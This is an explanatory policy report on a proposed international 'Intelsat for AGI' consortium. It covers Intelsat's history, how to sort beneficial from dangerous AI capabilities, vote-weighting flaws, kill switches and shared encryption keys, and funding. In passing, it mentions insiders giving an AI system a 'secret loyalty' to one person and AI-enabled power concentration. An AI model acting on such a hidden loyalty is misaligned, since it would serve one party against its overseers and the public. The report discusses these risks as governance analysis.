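The 1971 agreement replaced the idea of a single system with a procedure for reviewing others. A member that wanted a separate system for international public telecommunications had to consult Intelsat first. The Assembly of Parties, where each government had one vote, considered whether the new satellites were technically compatible with Intelsat's and whether they would cause it "significant economic harm". It then made a recommendation. For domestic satellites, the Assembly considered only technical compatibility.

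Intelsat could not punish a member that ignored its advice. The United States had failed to get binding decisions, but it still controlled the launches and could make its help depend on what the Assembly recommended. In October 1970 an American official told the Europeans that the United States would launch their satellites unless Intelsat made a negative finding, which they took to require two-thirds of the members to vote against them. The following February he changed the condition, so that two-thirds would have to vote in favour. If all 77 members voted, Europe would now need 52 votes instead of 26. *Beyond the Ionosphere* attributes the change to pressure from COMSAT and the American aerospace industry.

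The Americans and the Europeans also argued about what counted as Europe. American officials thought a European system offering telephone and television service within Europe would do measurable but not significant harm to Intelsat. They objected when the proposed telephone service extended to North Africa and the Middle East, where it would have taken more of Intelsat's traffic.

### How the restrictions eroded

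The American restrictions could not stop the Soviet Union from building its own satellite system, because it had its own rockets. The Office of Telecommunications Management had feared that a Soviet system, Intersputnik, might attract India and other countries around the Indian Ocean. Intersputnik was set up in 1971 but stayed small. Most Soviet long-distance traffic was domestic, and Forethought suggests that the Soviet Union had no strong reason to build an international network.

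Canada launched the first domestic satellite system in 1972, and the United States and Indonesia had followed by 1976. These satellites did not compete for most of Intelsat's international calls, but they gave more countries experience with the technology.

The restrictions also helped create a new supplier of rockets. In July 1973 European governments agreed to develop the Ariane launcher, which first flew in December 1979. Airbus's *Bringing the world together with European telecommunications* reports that Hubert Curien, who had led the French space agency, later credited Symphonie with contributing to that decision. Symphonie was only one cause, since France already wanted military and industrial independence from the United States and had been arguing for a European rocket since the 1960s. But the dispute over Symphonie made it harder for sceptics such as Britain to argue that Europe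 could rely on American launches.

Intelsat became one of Ariane's first commercial customers. Via Satellite dates Intelsat's first order to 1977 and reports that the order made it easier to argue for a private company to sell Ariane launches. Intelsat then launched some of its fifth-generation satellites on the rocket. Its purchase thus helped to establish the rocket that made the launch policy ineffective, even though the policy was supposed to protect Intelsat.

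Regional systems for Europe, the Arab countries and South-East Asia competed with Intelsat in the 1980s. The United States then dropped its opposition to rivals. The 1962 Act allowed additional American systems in the national interest, and in November 1984 President Reagan determined that separate international satellite systems met this condition. At first these systems could not connect to the public telephone network, which protected Intelsat's main business. By Whalen's account, one of the new companies, PanAmSat, competed with Intelsat from 1986. By 1999 PanAmSat and Intelsat each had 19 satellites.

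Cables, which launch policy could not affect, did more damage to Intelsat's telephone business. The first transatlantic fibre-optic cable, TAT-8, opened in 1988 and ended the price advantage that satellites had gained by then.

The United States had once withheld launches to protect Intelsat from competitors, but by the end of the 1990s it wanted Intelsat to become an ordinary company and compete on the same terms as they did. The Senate committee thought it unfair for one competitor to have the privileges of an intergovernmental organisation. Its bill barred Intelsat from selling directly to American customers until it privatised. Congress passed a version in 2000, and Intelsat privatised in 2001.

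### What remains of the public-service duty

The member governments kept a small organisation, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization (ITSO), to supervise the new company. Under a contract with ITSO, Intelsat had to maintain global coverage and connectivity, give customers access without discrimination, and honour "lifeline" contracts that protected service to poorer and more dependent countries.

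SES, a satellite company from Luxembourg, bought Intelsat for $3.1 billion in 2025. The FCC approved the sale in *Applications of SES S.A. and Intelsat S.A* (2025), finding that the duties would continue and that Intelsat's American licences would still require any successor to sign the contract with ITSO. But the last lifeline contracts had expired in 2019, leaving a promise of coverage and equal access with no guarantee of a low price.

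ITSO also depends on the company it supervises for its funding. It told the FCC that it needed a better arrangement, but the FCC declined to impose one. An ITSO planning paper, *Contribution from Coordinator on ToRs 1, 3 and 5*, recommends asking SES to settle the funding issue and to help with debts left over from Intelsat's bankruptcy. So a public-service duty that relied on income from a near-monopoly has shrunk since the near-monopoly ended.

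### Bans on competitors and bans on dangerous uses

Bans have the weakest precedent in Intelsat of the three instruments. The United States refused to launch satellites because they might take Intelsat's customers, and the 1971 agreement tested satellites for economic harm to Intelsat. Neither rule dealt with whether a satellite might hurt people. If France and West Germany had charged for Symphonie's services, they might have taken customers from Intelsat, but the satellite would have been no more dangerous.

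The 1971 agreement put one limit on use by barring Intelsat from supplying specialised services for military purposes. But its rules on separate systems did not apply to satellites that members built solely for national security. Intelsat therefore had the least control over the most dangerous uses of the technology.

The closest precedent for a ban on dangerous uses is American controls on rockets, which were separate from Intelsat. A rocket that can put a satellite into orbit can be modified to carry a nuclear warhead. In 1966 the United States offered to help a European organisation develop civilian launchers on condition that nobody used the technology in nuclear missiles or passed it on to other countries. Some officials hoped that civilian work would also draw French money and engineers away from missiles. France tested its own nuclear ballistic missiles anyway, and the United States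 later gave up the strategy.

This history offers some support for enforcing AI rules by controlling a scarce input. While the United States controlled the available rockets, it could make other countries follow even a non-binding recommendation. That control lasted about fifteen years after Early Bird, and the attempt to use it encouraged others to end it. Its end brought more competition and lower prices to the satellite market. If a ban on dangerous AI failed in the same way, the consequences could be much worse.

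The incentives would differ too. Intelsat's members had a financial interest in keeping competitors out because they shared its revenue. A consortium that banned a dangerous but profitable AI application would give up revenue, so its members would have a financial reason to relax the rule. Intelsat is a better precedent for the monopoly on certain training runs that MacAskill proposed in 2026, because that would also exclude competitors. But Intelsat provides no evidence that a commercial consortium would forbid its own customers to do something dangerous that they were willing to pay for.

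## Who would decide which AI applications to favour or forbid?

A consortium that paid for some AI applications and banned others would regularly have to judge which applications were good for the world. Intelsat's members argued about contracts and competitors, but they seldom had to make that judgement about a telephone call or a television broadcast. In his 2026 notes, MacAskill offered a way to sort AI capabilities and, separately, a set of voting rules, but he did not specify who would do the sorting.

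### Sorting capabilities by their effect on risk

MacAskill's note for Forethought on differential AI development divides capabilities into three groups.

| Group | MacAskill's examples | What the project should do |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | Automating AI research or chip design, engineering pathogens, acting as a superintelligence with wide powers in the real world | Limit |
| Generally beneficial | Cancer screening | Permit |
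| Actively helpful | Forecasting, policy analysis, ethical deliberation, negotiation, rapid education | Encourage |

MacAskill worries most about automated AI research because it would speed up progress and could turn a small lead over rivals into a decisive one.

The helpful tools would include forecasting systems that warn officials which AI capabilities are about to arrive, and policy tools that estimate the effects of possible responses. Tools for ethical deliberation might help people think through whether digital minds can have feelings, or combine the preferences of far more voters than governments can normally consult. Negotiation tools would look for agreements between companies or governments that both sides prefer. MacAskill expects human thinking to speed up much less than AI does, and hopes these tools would let decision-makers keep up for longer. Ideally, the tools would become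 superhuman in their own fields before more general or more dangerous systems arrived, as chess programs did.

The draft treaty for Intelsat for AGI, in Forethought's companion note, uses different categories. Its definition of "beneficial" covers both AI that improves reasoning and cooperation and AI that helps people live longer, happier lives. Forecasting and cancer screening therefore both qualify, and an official applying the treaty would have no instruction to fund forecasting first. Outside the project, members would stop training models to automate AI research, but the project itself would eventually build superintelligence. The members would therefore be deciding who may have the most dangerous capability rather than banning it for everyone.

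### One model can belong to all three groups

The same frontier model can summarise a patient's scan results, estimate the chance of a war and debug the software that trains its successor. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) cites analyses that found a correlation of over 95% between the computation used to train a model and its performance on standard benchmarks. If most abilities improve together as training runs grow, a company that trains a larger model for policy analysis will probably also get one that is better at AI research.

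Developers may still be able to separate the abilities despite the correlation, which describes overall scores across models of very different sizes. A developer could train a model harder on some tasks than on others. But chess is an unusually easy case because a chess program needs to know only chess. A good policy adviser has to understand economics, law, technology and what people are likely to do, and a model with that much knowledge is useful for many other things.

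States can also use some of the helpful capabilities against rivals. For example, an army can use forecasting to plan a surprise attack. Bostrom (2025) observes in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that highly capable AI could contribute to military planning, logistics, weapons research and cyber operations even if nobody designed it for military purposes.

Negotiation tools have a similar problem. MacAskill argues that a country can gain when its adversary also has AI that finds mutually beneficial deals. This is plausible for a tool that searches for such deals, but less plausible for one that works out the worst terms the other side would accept. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), which recommends speeding up coordination tools, warns that some of them could help small cliques gain and keep power. Tools for making binding commitments could also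 start a race to extort opponents with credible threats.

Safety research is even harder to classify. *AI Tools for Existential Security* names automated research into AI safety among the most promising applications, because it might help safety techniques keep pace with more capable systems. A model that can do this research has to design experiments, write training code and interpret the results. MacAskill would restrict these same skills because they can automate AI research in general. Forethought acknowledges in its appendices that automating research in one area may help to automate it in another. Someone at the consortium would have to decide whether to favour or restrict a particular model, and every company would have an interest in describing its work as safety research.

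### Paying for products instead of capabilities

A consortium can avoid part of this difficulty by paying for products. A capable model is only one ingredient of a useful application. Forethought lists others that a funder could supply:

- data from the specific task, and a way to grade how well a system performs it
- scaffolding, meaning software around a model that improves its performance on a particular job
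- computing power reserved for the application
- a usable interface, and institutions that are ready to adopt the product

A forecasting system could help either a health ministry or an army. The consortium could pay for cleaned-up records of past epidemics, a scoring system for outbreak forecasts, an interface for health officials and training in how to use it. An army would gain little from any of this, even if it used the same underlying model. The health and military capabilities would still overlap, but the funding would give the health ministry a working product sooner.

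Forethought's researchers expect that a funder could bring forward an obviously profitable AI application by only weeks or months, but might bring forward one that companies neglect by many months or even years. They argue that a small lead can matter when AI is improving quickly, because it may be enough for a protective application to arrive before the danger it guards against.

This reply works better for payments than for bans. An army can pay for its own attack-planning product if the consortium refuses to fund one. Even if the consortium bans the product, the capability remains in the model, and anyone with enough access can rebuild the product. A mistaken ban could also do more harm than a mistaken grant. A grant for a disappointing forecasting tool mostly wastes money, while a badly defined ban could stop safety research or let through a system that designs pathogens. The consortium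 could therefore use a rough version of MacAskill's classification to award grants, but would need a much more exact one to ban anything.

### How the votes add up

In Forethought's design, votes are allocated by ownership share in the project. The United States would hold 52%. The other eight founders (Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) would hold 15% between them, an average of less than 2% each. The plan reserves 10% for "countries in good standing", non-members that receive benefits in return for keeping to the limits on training. Half of this would be split equally among them and half in proportion to population. Later members, including companies, could buy the remaining 23% in stages.

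A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could settle them alone. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes. MacAskill's main text also requires the agreement of at least two thirds of the founders (six of the nine), but his draft treaty omits this condition.

Suppose first that every share carries a vote. The United States holds 52% and would need another 14.7 percentage points to reach the 66.7% required for a major decision. The nine founders together hold 67%, enough to pass one with a third of a point to spare. If an ally with a larger holding than that voted no, they would need outside votes. The United States could also reach two-thirds without the other eight founders, because the countries in good standing and the later buyers hold 33%. The draft treaty would let it win that way even if all eight voted no, but under the main text any four founders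 could block the decision, however few shares they held. Nothing could pass without the United States, because everybody else combined has 48%.

Companies and individuals would receive profits but no voting rights, and MacAskill does not specify whether the two-thirds requirement applies to all equity or only to voting shares. If companies bought the whole 23% and only voting shares counted, the United States would hold 52/77, or 67.5%, and could take major decisions alone. It would reach two thirds once 22 points of equity were excluded, since 52 is two thirds of 78. Unsold shares might be excluded too, in which case the United States would have 67.5% before any of the 23% was sold.

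It is also unclear whether countries in good standing would vote. The main text includes their 10% in its distribution of votes, while the draft treaty lists "influence over the decisions" only among the benefits of membership. The possible combinations give very different results:

| Shares that carry votes | Shares the project counts | US share of the count | What the US needs for two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
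| All 100 points | All 100 | 52% | 14.7 of the other 48 points |
| All except 23 held by companies | All 100 | 52% | 14.7 of the other 25 |
| All except 23 held by companies | Only the 77 that vote | 67.5% | Nothing |
| Only the founders' 67 | All 100 | 52% | 14.7 of the allies' 15 |
| Only the founders' 67 | Only the 67 that vote | 77.6% | Nothing |

Almost every ally would have a veto in the fourth case, and none would in the third and fifth unless the project kept the separate condition about founders. Treaty amendments also count as major decisions, so under the draft's rule a United States with 67.5% of the vote could amend the treaty without anyone else's consent.

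MacAskill presumably did not intend this, since he writes that the rules place "meaningful constraints on US power" over the most important decisions. Restoring the founders' condition to the treaty would fix the problem, and so would adopting the method in Intelsat's interim agreement, which required decisions to win a fixed number of votes more than the largest member held.

Countries could have vetoes instead of weighted votes. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty for restricting AI development, with an executive council that initially consists of the United States and China. Each could veto the decisions of the treaty's technical body, so neither could outvote the other and either could block a new restriction. In Intelsat for AGI, by contrast, China could join later and would have 23% if it bought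 every share on sale.

### What a simple majority could settle

The draft treaty for Intelsat for AGI lists nine kinds of major decision:

- which company or companies should develop AGI
- limits on the AI's "constitution", the document that describes how it should behave
- when to deploy a model
- when to release a model's weights, the trained numbers that anyone would need to run it
- whether to transfer intellectual property to private companies
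- whether to exclude a country or company that wants to join
- whether a non-member is in good standing
- amendments to the treaty
- enforcement of the project's agreements

A separate clause requires two thirds of the votes for the project's responsible scaling policy, which would guide how it develops more capable AI.

This list does not include grants, prizes, advance purchases, the budget or the division of computing power between applications. Decisions about these would count as ordinary, and the United States could make them alone. Intelsat's founders, by contrast, required extra votes for budgets and large contracts.

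The omission fits the purpose of the design. In the introduction to its series, Forethought says that other countries would have real influence over only a few decisions, while the United States would "call the shots day to day". This should make the project faster and more acceptable to Washington, but it would also let one government decide what "beneficial" means in practice. The United States could pay for systems that forecast its rivals' behaviour, and it could reject a negotiation tool that smaller members wanted. If the money came out of profits, the other shareholders would bear 48% of the cost once the project had sold all its equity.

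The allies would have some leverage through the vote on deployment. If the counting rule left them enough votes to block a new model, they could refuse to approve it until the United States agreed to fund a programme they cared about. But that vote concerns a whole model, which might support thousands of applications. Once the members had approved it, the American majority could choose which applications received subsidies and cheap computing.

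The rules for bans also have gaps. Members would need the project's approval to train models above a compute threshold, which the project could change over time. The draft doesn't list approving training runs or changing the threshold among the major decisions. Read literally, it would let the United States approve its own companies' large training runs and refuse those of its allies.

Enforcement requires two thirds of the votes, and nothing in the draft stops a member from voting on its own case, so the United States could use its 52% to block any penalty against itself. A high threshold encourages caution when members vote to release a model, but it causes delay when they vote to stop a dangerous one. The treaty could require two thirds of the votes to deploy a model but only one third to suspend it, though the American government might not accept giving the allies that much power.

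### The danger of a single powerful project

A consortium can steer AI applications only if it has power over the companies that might build them. Bostrom notes that when several companies compete, one that declines to develop a harmful product may lose the profits to a less careful rival. Anyone who wants the leading developer to have substantial influence over AGI's effects therefore has a reason to prefer one developer, or very few. Critics of centralisation object to a developer having that influence.

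Some of the most detailed criticism comes from Forethought itself, in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) by Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote the Intelsat report, and Tom Davidson. Their best guess, held with little confidence, was that merging Western AGI development into one project would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power.

They describe several ways this would happen. A single project would gather more resources than any one competitor has now, and fewer outsiders would have the expertise and the motive to expose its misconduct. Insiders could more easily give an AI system a secret loyalty to one person, for example. The project would also work more closely with the US government, which would leave fewer independent centres of power, and it would lose the main commercial reason to sell good products cheaply to many people. A consortium might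 therefore give the public worse access to AI than competing companies would, even if it had an excellent list of applications to promote.

Hadshar and Davidson accept that a single project could have internal checks and could let many companies adapt and sell its models. But they think these arrangements would be easier to reverse than competition. A monopoly can drop a promise of wide access just by changing its policy, without losing customers to a rival as a competing company would.

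They also doubted that the benefits would make up for this. Western companies would race each other less, but regulation might achieve that too, and China might respond by speeding up. The project's models would be harder to steal, but thieves would have more reason to try. They listed several things that could change their minds, including a robust way for a single project to sell advanced AI and prevent a coup, though they had not seen a convincing one.

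Supporters of joint projects concede much of this. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), Haydn Belfield proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies. He acknowledges that it would concentrate power further, "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one". He would weigh this against possible gains in safety, security and legitimacy, and compare the result with a single corporate or national project. Worldwide membership would not remove the problem either. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that a successful global project could become powerful compared with any single member country.

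Concentration of power is one of MacAskill's main hesitations about his design. Forethought notes in a footnote to the Effective Altruism Forum copy that his doubts have grown. He now thinks it more likely that AI will improve itself less explosively than he had feared, and that ordinary commercial incentives will lead companies to solve alignment, the problem of making AI do what people intend. Either would weaken the case for a monopoly.

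### Would a coalition be safer?

The first reply to the objection is that several governments would watch one another. MacAskill and Hadshar argue this in Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), using an extreme scenario. The first project to build AGI would decide the AGI's values and rules, and the project's board would probably have the final say. If AGI then led quickly to superintelligence, the project might gain enough economic and military power to act as a world government. They argue that a group of democracies would then be much safer than one country, because the others could resist if one government became authoritarian.

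They support this with a rough comparison. Moving from rule by one person to a government that represents a hundred million people multiplies the number represented by 10⁸, while moving from a few hundred million people to all eight billion multiplies it only by about ten. They also cite a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of respondents thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern. The figure was 31% in the surveyed countries most likely to join an AGI project.

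The comparison measures how many people have some representation, but not how much their votes count. By Bostrom's figures, the United States has about 4.2% of the world's population but would have 52% of the equity in Intelsat for AGI. MacAskill hopes that the allies would insist on checks, and that the typical democratic leader does not want to be a dictator. But on ordinary decisions, the American leader's character would matter more than the typical leader's.

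A coalition would also weaken outside checks. *AGI and World Government* points out that other countries might force a single government to share its AI by threatening war or withholding chipmaking equipment. They would find it harder to threaten a consortium that included the whole chip supply chain and had more military power. The allies inside the consortium would then have to provide those checks themselves.

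The narrower monopoly in MacAskill's note on differential development avoids part of the objection, because competition would continue in medicine, education and most other markets. But only the project would be allowed to automate AI research, so its competitors might stay in business but still fall far behind.

### Shared switches and divided models

MacAskill's design restrains the United States through other measures as well as votes. In the main text, only half of the project's computing power is on American soil, and the leaders of every founding country have access to kill switches for the data centres, in case the American government seizes the centres after the project has built AGI. The draft treaty keeps the division of computing power but leaves out the switches.

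MacAskill does not specify how many countries would have to act together. If any one of them could stop the project, New Zealand alone could veto everything it did. Bostrom describes a more flexible arrangement to protect foreign investors in an American AGI company. Each participating ally would hold a cryptographic key and regularly send a signed message to the data centres, which would run only while enough messages kept arriving. If there were eight allies and the minimum were three messages, at least six allies would have to withhold theirs to stop the data centres.

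The switches would have to work even if the country that housed the data centres tried to disable them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that international proposals of this kind depend on technology that is not yet good enough, including enforcement built into hardware. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a warning that a remote off-switch could deter even allied countries from using the chips that contain it, and recommends that no country should be able to activate such controls alone. MacAskill thinks the United States might well refuse to accept the switches. His fallback is for each founder to own some of the chips and be able to destroy its own. A small ally that destroyed its chips would reduce the project's computing power without stopping it.

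The main text also proposes encrypting the model's weights and dividing them among the founders, so that nobody could read them unless two thirds of the founders agreed. MacAskill suggests using Shamir's secret sharing. In its simplest form, the secret is the point where a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each person knows one other point on the line. Infinitely many lines pass through a single point, so one person learns nothing about the secret, but two people can draw the line and find it. For nine founders, the method would use a curve that takes six points to determine. Each founder would hold one point, and any six could unlock the model. The United States would need five other founders to agree, whatever its share of the equity.

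Dividing the encryption key would protect a stored model better than one in use. With ordinary methods, a computer has to decrypt a model to run it, so the founders would have to unlock the weights before anyone could use them. After that, the security of the data centres would matter more than the division of the key. MacAskill left the divided key out of the draft treaty too.

Both devices are designed for emergencies. An ally that disliked an American decision to fund military forecasting would be unlikely to shut down every data centre, since it would also lose its cancer screening and its share of the profits. It would need a vote on the budget to influence decisions of that size.

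Hadshar and Davidson suggest a different way to limit the project, by giving it fewer decisions to make. It might carry out only the initial training and safety testing, and then have to share models nearly as good as its best with several private companies, which would adapt them and choose which applications to sell. The project could still offer a prize for an epidemic-warning system. But to keep a dangerous application off the market, it would have to withhold the model from all the companies or supervise what each did with it.

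## Where would the money come from, and what would it pay for directly?

A consortium for AI might need two budgets of very different sizes, one to build frontier models and one to pay for chosen applications, such as an epidemic-warning system, that run on existing models. MacAskill has given rough cost estimates for the models but not for the applications. A consortium could pay for applications without building a frontier model, by funding teams that use models companies already sell.

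### The cost of building models

In a note for Forethought, MacAskill wants the project to fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. He argues that a project with a decisive lead could slow down at crucial moments, and that companies would want to work on it. He accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, in exchange for more control over its development. He expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if current trends continue, and thinks governments might find it politically difficult to put that much into one project, let alone $10 trillion.

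His proposed equity split suggests who would pay. Founders would invest in proportion to their equity, and later members would buy theirs. Countries in good standing would apparently receive their 10% free, so the other members would have to cover the full cost in return for 90% of the equity. If they all paid the same price per share, the United States, with 52% of the equity, would pay 52/90 of the cost, or 57.8%.

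| Who pays | Share of the bill | $1 trillion run | $3 trillion run | $10 trillion run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 57.8% | $578 billion | $1.73 trillion | $5.78 trillion |
| Other eight founders | 16.7% | $167 billion | $500 billion | $1.67 trillion |
| Later buyers | 25.6% | $256 billion | $767 billion | $2.56 trillion |

Private companies now make commitments on something like this scale, but over much longer periods. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing and infrastructure, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*. About $70 billion of this is due within twelve months. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* reports that roughly half of the total is due by 2030 and the rest by 2045. The total covers almost twenty years and includes computing for Anthropic's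 customers, but it is still less than MacAskill's figure for a single training run.

That figure may be too high. Anthropic spent nearly $9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). At that rate, a $1 trillion run would equal more than fifty years of its spending. But it had spent about a quarter as much a year earlier. If its spending kept quadrupling each year, it would pass $1 trillion a year in 2029 ($18 billion × 4³ ≈ $1.15 trillion), though investors might well refuse to finance such growth for that long.

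A group of countries without the United States would have fewer contributors. Leicht argues in *The Moonshot* that governments would have to pay for such a project because these countries' capital markets are too shallow. Tom Reed reports that Leicht estimates the cost at about $500 billion over four years. By comparison, Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* expects five American technology companies to make more than $700 billion in capital investments in 2026 alone, much of it for AI.

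Governments could make part of their contribution in services or products instead of money, as the draft treaty for Intelsat for AGI allows. MacAskill suggests they could also commission power plants and relax planning and environmental rules for data centres, which might matter as much as cash if electricity is what limits the project.

### The cost of supporting applications

Existing funds for AI safety and beneficial uses of AI are far smaller. The closest equivalent to a shared international fund is the Alignment Project, led by the AI Security Institute, a British government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. In February 2026 the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* valued the fund at over £27 million (about $36 million), for 60 projects in eight countries. Its backers include Canadian and Australian public bodies,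 charities, and companies such as Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million.

The average grant is therefore about £450,000. The project funds research into making AI systems behave as people intend, so it is a better model for how a consortium might pool money than for what it might buy. Such funding can also lapse easily. The government announced a second round for the summer of 2026, but the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* now describes applications as closed and a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely.

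The Paris Peace Forum's *Unlocking Public-Interest Research on Cyber-Capable AI* (2026) estimates that philanthropists give about $1 for AI safety and security research for every $400 that others invest in AI capabilities. This ratio is very rough. It is based on an assumed $200 million or so a year of philanthropy, which would imply only $80 billion of investment in capabilities. Brookings cites an estimate of nearly $286 billion for private AI investment in the United States in 2025, which would make the ratio about 1 to 1,400. But neither ratio includes what governments and AI companies spend on safety.

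The largest recent pledge comes from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. In March 2026 it promised $1 billion in grants over the following year, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) lists Alzheimer's research, public health data and preparation for biological threats among the foundation's interests, several of which a consortium might share. A smaller programme, which the foundation announced in October, gives $50 million to 163 American nonprofits exploring how AI could help with community services, the arts and local journalism, according to the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026).

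A consortium that spent $1 billion a year on applications would match the foundation's pledge. That would pay for more than 1,600 grants a year at the Alignment Project's average grant size, but it would be only 0.1% of the cost of a $1 trillion training run. Some of the money would have to cover running costs. For example, health ministries would use a working epidemic-warning system every day, and somebody would have to pay for the computing.

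### Shares, taxes and fees

Selling shares lets a project spend money before it has earned any. Anthropic (2026) raised about $118 billion this way in November 2026, with $91.6 billion from its stock-market debut, the largest on record, and $26.0 billion from a private sale to seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. MacAskill's project would sell its last 23% of equity in stages to finance successive training runs. But a $1 trillion run would cost more than eight times the total Anthropic raised.

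Member governments could also contribute tax money without expecting a profit. Such funding suits applications that few people would buy, although a new government may cancel its predecessor's contribution. Usage fees, which provided Intelsat's ordinary income, don't depend on annual budget votes, but the project can collect them only once it has something to sell.

A small charge on revenue could support a large programme of applications. Khaleej Times reported that Anthropic's revenue was running at $81 billion a year by the end of October 2026. If a consortium earned that much and set aside 1%, it would have $810 million a year for applications, more than twenty times the Alignment Project's first round.

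A consortium that depends on profits has a reason to favour the applications that earn the most. Suppose it has enough spare computing power to run a coding assistant or an outbreak-forecasting system, but not both. Companies would pay $10 million for the assistant, which is worth $12 million to them. Health ministries in poor countries could pay only $2 million for the forecasts, which would prevent $30 million of losses. A consortium that needed the money would choose the assistant, although the forecasts would do more good.

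Leading AI companies run short of computing. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's customers wanted more computing than it had, and it bought $5 billion of short-term capacity at much higher prices than it pays under long-term contracts, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. A company in that position gives up sales whenever it reserves chips for users who cannot pay. Anthropic's commitments were also nearly seven times its cash and short-term investments, so it needs high revenue for years. A consortium that signed similar contracts would face the same pressure.

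OpenAI's history gives some evidence that commercial work can reduce charitable spending. Its nonprofit's reported expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, the year it set up a for-profit business, according to WTOP News. Part of the fall is presumably due to research moving into the new company. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor, cautioned that tax forms are not well suited to showing how far OpenAI's activities serve its mission.

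The for-profit business later made the nonprofit rich. At the end of 2025 the foundation's shares and share rights were worth about $167 billion, but it gave only about $41 million in grants that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The $1 billion pledge is a large increase, and it depended on the company's commercial success. So equity can eventually pay for a great deal of public benefit, but the money may come years after the technology it was supposed to influence.

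Profit is often a useful guide too. If hospitals pay for a cancer-screening system, they probably find it helpful, whereas a grant committee can spend years supporting a tool that nobody wants. The bias matters most when the people who benefit can't pay, or when everybody benefits whether they pay or not.

MacAskill says one advantage of a monopoly on AGI is the chance to speed up uses with less economic or military value. But his design pays members a share of the profits, so they would lose money whenever they voted for such uses over more profitable ones. A treaty could reduce the temptation to neglect these less profitable uses by reserving a fixed percentage of revenue for them. Members would then have to amend the treaty to cut that funding, instead of voting for a smaller budget each year.

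### Grants or an in-house team?

With grants, a consortium can support several approaches at once and stop funding those that fail, but grants are slow. An American philanthropist told the Paris Peace Forum that payment comes, at best, five months after the call for proposals. As of early 2026, the length of the cyber tasks that frontier models could complete on their own was doubling every 4.7 months. By the time a team received money for a defence against one generation of models, attackers could already have the next.

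Faster decisions might not be much worse, because the slow ones are not very reliable. The Paris Peace Forum cites research in which two reviewers of the same proposal agreed only slightly more often than they would by chance. One European foundation has used a lottery to choose among applications that passed a quality threshold but that reviewers could not reliably rank. A consortium could do the same for small grants, though a lottery would be harder to defend for a $50 million project.

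Teams that receive funding may also need access to AI models. The Paris Peace Forum counts 87 notable AI models from industry in 2025 and one from academia, so most outside researchers depend on companies for access. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) points out that companies may restrict that access to protect their trade secrets, which could prevent people from developing socially valuable uses. A consortium could offer deeper access along with its grants if it owned a frontier model, but otherwise it would have to negotiate with companies for that access.

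An in-house team would have that access from the start and could begin work without a call for proposals. Such a team would be most useful for applications that need close control of a dangerous capability, such as automated safety research. The consortium would have to compete with AI companies for staff, but a public body can do this on a modest scale. The UK AI Security Institute has recruited more than 100 technical people, including senior staff from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

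In an in-house project, the officials who choose an approach also judge whether it is working, and they may be reluctant to close a project that employs their colleagues. They may also lack local knowledge. A central team could build a forecasting model, but a health ministry would know better which records are reliable and which warnings its staff would act on. The consortium might therefore build the sensitive core itself and give grants for data, the interface and training.

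### Contracts in proportion to contributions

Members that pay for applications will probably want their own companies to build them. The European Space Agency (ESA) has a rule for this called geographic return, which aims to give each member country's companies a share of ESA's contracts close to the country's share of the contributions. ESA measures the return by dividing the share of contracts by the share of contributions, and the ideal result is about 1. A country that provides 10% of the money and wins 8% of the contracts has a return of 0.8.

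Suppose an AI consortium adopted the rule and had $1 billion for applications, 10% of it from Germany. German companies would be due about $100 million of contracts. If they made the best bids for only $40 million of the work, the consortium would have to give them another $60 million of work by accepting worse bids or by dividing projects so that a German company could build one part. Dividing a project creates more contracts to manage and more places where the parts may not fit together. The Netherlands might have an even larger problem, because it is essential to making chips but may not have many companies that build good forecasting software.

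The rule also has a political purpose, because governments find it easier to justify contributions that come back to domestic companies. An AI consortium that instead followed Intelsat's best-bid rule might get better applications from a smaller budget, but it would disappoint members with weaker industries.

ESA's optional programmes could be a more useful feature to copy. All members pay for a core programme according to their national income, but each chooses which optional programmes to join. Countries that wanted outbreak forecasting could fund it together in the same way, even if the American majority in Intelsat for AGI had no interest in it. But some might wait for others to pay, since an early warning also helps countries that did not contribute.

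MacAskill's plan already includes a geographic rule. To keep one government from controlling all the computers, it would place half the computing in the United States and half in the other founding countries. If the location of the data centres counted as the return, the other founders would provide 16.7% of the money and host 50% of the computing, a return of 3.0. The United States would provide 57.8% of the money and host the other 50%, a return of 0.87. MacAskill notes that electricity is generally cheaper in the United States than in the other likely founding countries, so members would pay extra for this security.

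### Selling shares to the whole world

Bostrom's Open Global Investment model would raise the money from private investors and would not need a new treaty organisation. One or more companies would develop AGI, and people, pension funds and governments almost anywhere could buy their shares. Each company's home government would regulate it and promise not to seize it. Bostrom illustrates how the model could separate profit from control by describing shares with one, ten or a thousand votes each. Anyone could buy the one-vote shares, while the others might be open only to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI.

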